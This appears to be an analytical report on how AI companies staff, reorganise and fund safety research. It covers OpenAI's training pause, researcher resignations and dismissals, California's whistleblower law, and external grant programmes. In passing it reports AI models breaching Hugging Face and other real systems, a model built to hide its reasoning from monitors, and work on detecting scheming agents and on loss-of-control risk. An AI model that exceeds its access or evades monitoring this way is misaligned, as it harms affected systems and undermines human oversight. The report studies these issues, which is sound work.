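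OpenAI had another reason to act besides the attack, because it had found on 7 August that Astra might be Critical for cyberattack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the company's Preparedness Framework already committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it accepted that the incident had shown the urgency.

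OpenAI stopped the research models immediately after the attack, before its 7 August decision about Astra, so the attack is the obvious cause. It began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools after that decision, which it gave as the reason. Either the attack or the decision, or both, could have caused the two-week pause. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. The combination of a public accident, a written commitment and a worrying test result was also new, so nobody can tell whether any one of them would have been enough alone.

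Later decisions also required companies to give up sales or reassign staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A company that holds back a finished product gives up sales, so this is better evidence of its priorities than a new job title. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic had also found that its models had breached real systems during tests. It moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

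Most of these resources went to security and monitoring, which help prevent another attack of the same kind. Some of Anthropic's 150 engineers may not count as safety staff, since reliability can simply mean keeping a service running. The benefit to long-term alignment research is less clear. OpenAI wrote that it was investing aggressively in the subject but gave no figure. It moved safety and alignment work into the more secure research environments first, so those researchers waited less than many of their colleagues.

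### Five explanations for a reorganisation

OpenAI removed the head of its Preparedness team within weeks of a public accident, which is odd if such accidents make safety more valuable to a company. TNW's report focused on the timing. But OpenAI's wider reorganisation was already under way by 10 July, so executives may have decided on the change before they knew about the attack.

Observers have offered several explanations for this and earlier changes. Each predicts something that outsiders could look for:

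| Explanation | What outsiders should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Routine change | The company reorganises other teams about as often, and the safety work continues |
| A leader's exit | Teams end when their leader leaves, and survive when the leader stays |
| Commercial pressure before a share listing | Changes cluster before the listing, and work that costs money or delays products suffers most |
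| Better integration | The same people continue their work, see new models earlier and fix problems sooner |
| Internal conflict | Arguments over resources or authority come first, and people leave in protest |

Internal conflict best explains the end of Superalignment. The team's researchers had complained about compute, and one of its leaders repeated the complaint in public and then joined a competitor. The team also closed when its leaders left, as the second explanation predicts. But according to Kahn's sources, OpenAI refused the team's requests for compute before the leaders resigned, so the departures look like a result of the conflict.

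AGI Readiness is a better example of a team closing because its leader left. It closed when Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI publicly supported his plans. But his departure doesn't fully explain the closure, because OpenAI could have appointed a successor, as it did at Preparedness after Aleksander Madry moved. A leader's exit gives a company a convenient time to close a team, but the company still has to decide not to replace the leader. Brundage and OpenAI might also have disagreed but stayed polite in public, which would have looked much the same to outsiders.

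Mission Alignment is a counterexample, because OpenAI closed the team while its leader was still at the company. OpenAI called the closure routine, and the fact that it has also closed teams unrelated to safety, including two robotics teams, supports that account. To test it properly, researchers would need a list of every team OpenAI has created and closed, but no such list is public. A count based on news stories would make safety teams look unusually short-lived even if they weren't, because journalists are more likely to report the end of a safety team than the end of a payments team.

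The commercial explanation is most prominent in the dispute over Preparedness. According to TNW's summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before an initial public offering, a first sale of shares to the public. Cutting the wage bill seems an unlikely motive, since nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI may instead have wanted fewer managers who could slow a launch, although it then delayed its own training in August and shelved a model in September, both of which are expensive for a company about to sell shares.

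The commercial explanation can account for adding safety work as well as cutting it, because investors may also dislike scandals, which would give a company preparing a listing a reason to look careful. As a result, it doesn't predict which will happen. A narrower version would be more useful, and might predict, for example, that OpenAI will protect safety work that reassures investors, such as security, and neglect work that they never hear about. The commercial explanation also does little to explain why OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024, about two years earlier.

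Companies usually cite integration as their reason for reorganising safety teams. The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from Meta, where former members of the Responsible AI team joined the group that soon released safety tools. Integration can't explain Google's decision in August 2026 to move its AI responsibility staff away from the people who build Gemini. Some of those staff objected, which suggests conflict as a reason, but they objected after hearing of the move, so that dispute can't have caused it.

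Integration and commercial pressure are especially hard to tell apart at OpenAI, because both would lead to a smaller central team, more safety staff among the developers and shorter delays. But if OpenAI wanted integration, its biology and cyber specialists should now have at least as much compute as before July 2026 and start testing each model earlier in its training, whereas if it mainly wanted to launch faster, they should have less compute and less time. OpenAI has not published figures for either.

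## Resignation, dismissal and speaking up

Employees who object to what their company is doing can leave, or they can stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice covers anything from a private conversation with a manager to an open letter, and a researcher who resigns and then publishes an essay explaining why uses both. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that makes people argue for longer before they leave.

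Exit (leaving) can weaken voice (complaining from within). One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railways, which lost freight customers to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service left first, and they would also have complained loudest, so managers felt little pressure to improve. Similarly, if the most worried half of a safety team resigns, the least worried half will handle the next alarming test result. But managers also listen more to people who might leave, so voice tends to be strongest among those who could easily leave but haven't yet.

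### Who has bargaining power

Few people can do research on frontier models, and competitors want to hire them. A senior alignment researcher who threatens to resign on principle therefore has more leverage than a payroll clerk, whose employer can advertise the job. The company may look for months for a replacement while the researcher does the same work for a competitor, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

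After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days. This showed that staff at AI companies can have a lot of bargaining power, but they used it to restore a chief executive, so such power doesn't necessarily help safety.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people whose work involved bringing ethical principles into technology companies' products. The interviewees had to persuade product teams to adopt new practices, usually without the authority to insist. They struggled to get attention before a launch, and to show results in companies that rewarded whatever they could measure. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues whose help and knowledge they relied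 on. The study predates the recent growth of frontier safety work and mostly concerned harms such as unfair treatment of users.

A study based on 25 interviews found that raising a problem was a personal risk, and a greater one for people from marginalised backgrounds. The interviews showed how this happened but not how common it was. A frontier safety researcher with three job offers risks less by annoying a product manager than most of those interviewees did, though she faces the same pressures from launch dates and reorganisations.

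### What five leavers were placed to see

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He had also been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership, according to Fortune (2025). As co-leader of the Superalignment team, Leike knew firsthand how much compute the team asked for and how much it got, and other people later confirmed his complaint about compute. Other teams did the safety work on existing products, so he was less well placed to judge it.

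When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of AGI Readiness, announced his departure in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He had worked on this question at OpenAI but knew other companies only from outside. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial. He said he was leaving because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. His departure is therefore weak evidence of a quarrel, but his judgement about readiness doesn't depend on one.

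Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He didn't specify why he was leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he had crises beyond AI in mind and planned to study poetry. Sharma must have learned a great deal in his job about how Anthropic prevents misuse, but in the published extracts he names no decision that an outsider could investigate.

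Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who resigned from OpenAI the same week, made a narrower complaint that outsiders can check over time. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements in ChatGPT and keep them from influencing its answers, and she expected commercial pressure to weaken those promises.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest phase of a model's training. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. His post drew more than 115 million views, the largest audience of anyone who left.

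Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But he worried about what competition would lead to, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". So he is a good witness to how fast models were improving and what colleagues said privately about the danger, but not to any particular breach of Anthropic's rules.

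Coxon's financial position makes him more believable. Anthropic's staff receive their first shares after six months, and he left two months before that. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly, and an industry-wide slowdown could reduce the value of those shares. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

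### Robinson's case against iterative deployment

David Robinson had seen more of OpenAI's release process than any of these five. He led the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework during his three and a half years there, The Indian Express reports. On 10 September 2026 he was still advertising for an editor to join him. Within a month he had resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

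His target was iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI relies heavily on iterative deployment, and trusts itself to solve problems as they come up.
2. A company that works this way is bound to have failures from time to time.
3. The failures get bigger as the systems become more capable.
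4. A big enough failure, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems, would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.
5. Current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave safely after release, so a company can't rule out such a failure beforehand.

Robinson concludes that "the time for trial and error is over".

He had recent examples for the second premise, including the attack on Hugging Face. In another example, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for responding to serious alarms applied here, staff took five times as long as it allowed. The third premise is plausible, but a few incidents in one summer can't establish a trend.

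The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Robinson holds up nuclear power and aviation as models, but Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that those industries learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. Trial and error worked for them because other people survived each accident and could change the rules. That approach fails only if one accident could be final. Robinson supported this premise by citing Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Christiano had written that there was a serious risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

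OpenAI replied that it was working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, as Mint reports. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had done both in the previous two months, so this statement is a fair answer to the suggestion that it never puts caution before a launch. But the statement does not answer the fifth premise well, because a company can only pause for dangers it has noticed.

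Robinson proposed that AI companies draw on safety expertise from other fields, and that before anyone builds significantly more capable models, researchers develop a science for making sure that models behave well when unobserved. In support of the first proposal, he wrote that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. He can't have met everyone at the company, but he wrote its safety reports, so people with that experience would have had good reason to meet him.

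The second proposal would amount to a long pause if the science progressed slowly, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports no test for when the science would be good enough. Robinson had considered staying to argue for change, but thought staff were too busy rushing from one launch to the next to take on something so large.

### How leavers and stayers can mislead

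People who leave are not a random sample of the staff. Suppose Alder AI, the hypothetical company, has 100 safety researchers, of whom 20 think it is reckless. Over a year, ten of those 20 resign. Eight of the other 80 also resign because they want a change, though they are content with the company.

| Group | Researchers | Think Alder is reckless | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 100 | 20 | 20% |
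| Those who left | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Those who stayed | 82 | 10 | 12% |

A journalist who interviewed only people who had left would find concern nearly three times as common as it was among the original staff. The figure would probably be even higher, because people who leave contented seldom announce it publicly. Surveying only the remaining staff would lead a manager to underestimate concern, especially if some of the ten remaining critics kept quiet to protect their shares or promotions. Opinion would also appear to have improved since last year because critics had left, even though nobody had changed their mind.

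Counting opinions doesn't settle who is right, however. The ten people who resigned may have left because they had read the worst test results, or they may have lost an argument over a budget and then judged everything else at the company more harshly. Leike's complaint about compute fits both explanations, since he had the best information about his team's requests and the most reason to resent the refusals.

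People's reasons for staying are just as hard to infer. Some think the company is doing well, while others think it is doing badly but would do worse without them. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic while publicly agreeing with Coxon, so outsiders can't assume that everyone who stays is satisfied.

Specific claims suffer least from these problems. If a former employee says that a training run continued for two and a half hours after an alarm, the company can deny it or produce the records, regardless of how he felt when he left. To assess a claim that the culture is broken, readers have to rely much more on his judgement and on how many colleagues independently say the same.

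### The terms OpenAI withdrew

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company and not to disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. He then gave details to Kelsey Piper of Vox, who published them the day after Leike resigned. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms and would not cancel their vested equity. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity clause.

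The old terms make it hard to interpret the silence of people who left OpenAI before 2024. A researcher who left in 2021 and said nothing may have had no complaints, or may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Silence from someone who left in 2025 is better evidence that they were content, though some people still keep quiet because they want to work in the industry again.

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). The signers asked companies to give up agreements that prevent criticism over risks, support a culture of open criticism, and create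 an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts. In 2024, a company could run a dangerous experiment without breaking any law. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

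### Three dismissals in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. About a week later, the company dismissed them in simultaneous meetings.

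All three had been working on subjects related to the leak. Many AI models write out their reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought, which people and automated monitors can read for signs of bad intentions. Balesni had drafted a proposal that companies agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. He said that OpenAI had allowed him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he had removed company secrets first. Greenblatt also helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. Wang had campaigned for slower AI development. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking to The Information. Greenblatt denies doing so.

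OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a note of 9 October, its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

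The researchers say that they never got a written explanation and never shared confidential information with outsiders. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* gives the reasons they say they were told in person. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang says she was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, that she had asked staff to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive within minutes. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

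Public criticism alone doesn't seem to explain the dismissals. On 10 September, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. The next day, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports. Both kept their jobs for about three more weeks. But an argument about how to design the next model could harm OpenAI far more than an alarming post. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he believes his warnings about monitoring were the real reason he was fired.

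The two accounts could also both be partly true. Many employees may break a rule on messaging apps, and the company may enforce it only against one it considers troublesome. Outsiders cannot check this because there is no public information on how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal for work. An earlier case is also hard to judge. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

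Understanding AI points out that OpenAI's denial can't reassure its remaining staff much, because a company that had retaliated would deny it too. Likewise, the researchers would probably deny leaking secrets even if they had done so. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations.

In an open letter, the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors and not use their dismissal as a "pretext" for dropping it, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI did not drop the promise, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with such groups, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls a key early test. The November agreements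 offered little reassurance on this point, since only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees.

### What California's law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 has protected some whistleblowers at frontier developers since January 2026. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

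A covered employee can report such information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company must not punish her for doing so or use a contract to stop her. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made a report at least monthly, and pass reports to directors and officers every quarter.

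If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof helps employees a great deal because the company holds most of the records.

The law partly meets the demands in the Right to Warn letter, since employees can now report a severe danger even if nobody has broken a law. But it doesn't list journalists, or nonprofits such as METR and Redwood, among those they can report to. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Those discussions might count as protected reports if they described a severe enough danger, but his messages to Greenblatt would not. Coxon might not have been protected under this law even if he had reported to the attorney general, because his job was to train models, not to manage their risks.

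### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees can also reduce the risk of speaking up by doing it together, since a company can dismiss three researchers far more easily than several hundred. In July 2026, staff at the major AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier company employees. If she was right, at least 90 per cent did not sign, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed, feared the consequences or never saw the letter.

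These employees wanted their employers to face limits that no company would accept alone, whereas the 13 signers of 2024 had asked for permission to criticise. A researcher can support such limits without accusing her own managers of anything, which probably made signing easier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing in September, after Coxon's resignation. The resignation came closer in time to the executives' change of position than the letter from more than a thousand colleagues did. But the letter had given the idea its name, and the Hugging Face attack and METR's report on it had also come in between, so the order of events can't show which of them, if any, persuaded the executives.

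## How companies fund safety research outside their walls

AI companies also pay for safety research by people they don't employ, mostly at universities and nonprofits. These researchers can pursue ideas outside any company's plans, and they keep their jobs when a company reorganises its own teams. But their projects depend on continued funding from the company or from a fund it contributes to.

### Four forms of support

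A direct grant is money for a project that the company chooses. A pooled fund has several donors and one selection process. A fellowship pays a person to do research for a fixed period, usually with a mentor. Support in kind is model access, credits, compute or mentoring instead of cash. A credit is a prepaid allowance for using a company's models or computers.

Suppose Alder AI, a hypothetical company, wants to help a university laboratory study why coding agents hide their mistakes. Alder could make a direct grant, sending the lab $300,000 after its staff read the lab's proposal. It could instead give the money to a pooled fund, and might not hear of the lab until the fund's reviewers had chosen it. It could offer a fellowship, paying one of the lab's students for six months and finding her a mentor. Or it could provide support in kind by giving the lab $300,000 worth of access to its models.

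| Form | Who chooses | Who pays | What the recipient gets | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | The company's staff | The company, sometimes with a partner | Cash for a project | The money runs out and the company offers no more |
| Pooled fund | An administrator and its reviewers | Several companies, charities or governments | Cash, sometimes with compute | The donors don't give again, or nobody will run it |
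| Fellowship | The company, sometimes with a nonprofit | Usually the company | A stipend, a mentor and some compute | A fixed date, unless the company starts another round |
| Support in kind | The company | The company, in its own services | Credits, access or advice | The researcher uses up the credits, or the company withdraws access |

### OpenAI's Fast Grants

OpenAI combined two of these forms in December 2023, when it offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it to live on and half for compute and other research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised to answer within four weeks of the deadline.

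OpenAI ran the programme but may not have been its main donor. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. OpenAI's announcement did not give the split. If the commenter was right, OpenAI contributed $5 million or less.

Applications for OpenAI's Superalignment grants were due by 18 February 2024, according to For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, so applicants should have had their answers by mid-March. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May, before any student fellowships starting that autumn would have begun. Its announcement of the grants credited Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov among the contributors, and all four had left the company by the end of May.

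Closing a team doesn't cancel grants the company has already signed, so the students and labs may have been paid in full. But the launch terms had promised only one round of grants, and the people who had designed the programme were no longer there to read the results or argue for a second.

The payments are hard to trace. *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* (Griffin, 2026) puts the total grants made by OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024 at $7.6 million, less than the planned total for the Fast Grants alone. The rest may have come from the company, from Schmidt, or in later instalments. Kindora's grant listing, *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, includes Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley among the nonprofit's recent recipients, but doesn't link them to a particular programme.

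### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. That October, they and four philanthropic donors set up a pooled fund of more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The philanthropic donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

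At first, the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the fund independently of its donors and began the first round of grants in April 2024, as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains. Late that year, the fund asked for proposals for a second round. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum began managing the fund directly.

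The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* followed in December 2025, about a year after the call for proposals. It named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and Morgan State University received money to compare how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The Forum did not say whether the change of manager had delayed the grants. After a year's wait, a proposal to test the best agents of late 2024 would have been out of date, because several newer models had surpassed them.

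The takeover kept the fund going, but it put the donor companies' association in charge of grants that an independent body used to administer. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. It has not announced plans to raise more, so the fund looks likely to end when this money runs out.

### From a donation to a virology test

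AI companies and regulators wanted to know whether a frontier model could help someone with bad intentions do dangerous work on viruses. To answer this, the pooled fund supported SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in developing the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

The money took four steps to become a result:

1. From October 2023, the companies and philanthropists paid into the fund.
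2. Meridian ran the selection, presumably in the first round, since the second-round grants came after the test was finished.
3. SecureBio and its collaborators wrote questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and had both experts and AI models answer them.
4. In April 2025, they published the results. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent.

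The process took about 18 months and produced a test that every developer could use. Companies can justify such work more easily when they share the cost. If Alder and three rivals split the cost of a similar test equally, Alder would come out ahead as long as its own benefit exceeded a quarter of the total cost.

SecureBio might have found the money elsewhere, so the fund can't take all the credit for the test. The Forum wrote that it had supported the test, but didn't say the test would have been impossible without it. The fund evidently valued the work, though, since SecureBio was also among the 11 recipients in the second round, this time to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

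### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, runs a larger pooled fund, the Alignment Project. It launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Applicants first sent an expression of interest. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* set the deadline for 10 September and the results for 17 September, which left a week to review the submissions.

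The AI Security Institute received more than 800 funding applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. In February 2026, the institute announced 60 winners, about 7 per cent of the applications and 59 per cent of the shortlist.

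By then, new donors had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Besides cash, the institute can offer them compute, credits and an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with.

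Some of the projects are unlike most company research. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules, incentives and information could keep an AI system under control. Among other things, they are asking what changes when designers can make an agent forget. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to act as possible.

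LawZero's project falls under safety by design, one of the three areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are helping to pay for it through a fund whose reviewers, rather than the companies, chose the project. Multi-agent safety was another of these areas, and in 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on it. Companies may fund outsiders to do work that they have little commercial reason to do themselves, perhaps because a grant costs much less than a new team.

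OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million) to the Alignment Project. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers the gift, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI said its money did not influence the selection and only paid for more of the projects the reviewers had already vetted. This is plausible for the first round, because applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced the gift, and the institute named the winners the day after the announcement.

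### The second round that did not open

When the AI Security Institute named the winners, it wrote that applications for the next round would open that summer. Its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. But by August, the institute had written in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

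The institute gave no reason, but it may have run out of money. The fund had £27 million in February, and the institute later reported that it had awarded more than that in the first round, so a second round would have needed new donations. If the institute had spread the same money over three annual rounds, it could have funded about 20 projects of the same average size each year. The fund would have lasted until 2028, but two-thirds of the projects would have started a year or two later, and some of the best applicants would have found other work.

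Without a new round, a researcher who narrowly missed a grant in 2025 and spent the spring improving her proposal can't resubmit it, and a winner who hoped to continue after the first grant ran out can't apply for another. Existing grants are unaffected.

### Fellowships

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or at Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley that supports AI safety research. OpenAI doesn't require particular academic qualifications, but it expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

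Fellows get credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. They can test how a released model behaves when a user misleads it, or build a better monitor for AI agents, but they can't trace an unwanted behaviour back through the model's training. They have much less access than OpenAI's embedded evaluators.

The Anthropic Fellows Program also pairs outside researchers with mentors from the company. Such programmes are good at bringing people into the field because they pay newcomers to learn from specialists. They are less suitable for long projects. OpenAI's fellowship lasts less than five months, which is too short for an experiment that needs a year of data. When the stipend ends, fellows need jobs, and the company whose staff mentored them is an obvious place to apply. A fellowship can therefore bring more people into safety research while reducing the number who work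 independently.

### Credits instead of cash

Thinking Machines, the AI company that Lilian Weng joined after OpenAI, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits are for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models (training them further on new examples). The company announced the programme in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), soon after releasing two open-weight models of its own.

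The suggested projects suit this kind of support. For example, researchers could train a model to find and patch security holes, then measure whether it had also become better at attacking. They could also try to build safeguards that still work after someone deliberately trains a model to ignore them. Both experiments consist largely of fine-tuning, so credits for a fine-tuning service would cover much of the cost, but not the researcher's living expenses.

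Credits also usually cost the company less than their face value. If Alder charges $50,000 for computing that costs it $20,000 to provide, a $50,000 credit costs it $20,000, or even less if the chips would otherwise be idle. But if Alder is turning customers away for lack of chips, the same credit costs it $50,000 in lost sales. Companies are therefore likely to give the most credits when demand is weak, though researchers need them just as much when it is strong.

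OpenAI has moved its Cybersecurity Grant Program towards credits. The programme began as a $1 million initiative to improve and measure AI's usefulness to people who defend computer networks. In February 2026, OpenAI refocused it on the large-scale use of its models for defence and committed $10 million in credits, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. Recipients can spend the credits only on OpenAI's models, and much of the money will help people use those models rather than study them.

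Two smaller programmes from 2026 are only partly about safety. In August, OpenAI chose 14 policy projects from more than 400 proposals and gave them a total of $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for six months of work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). Some will examine AI safety, but the project from Korea uses AI to study how well the National Assembly oversees the government. In November, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the research teams will control their own conclusions.

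### What the OpenAI Foundation has pledged and paid

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could pay for far more safety research than all these programmes together. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. About $140.2 billion of that was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, so the Foundation could spend very little of it straight away. It had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

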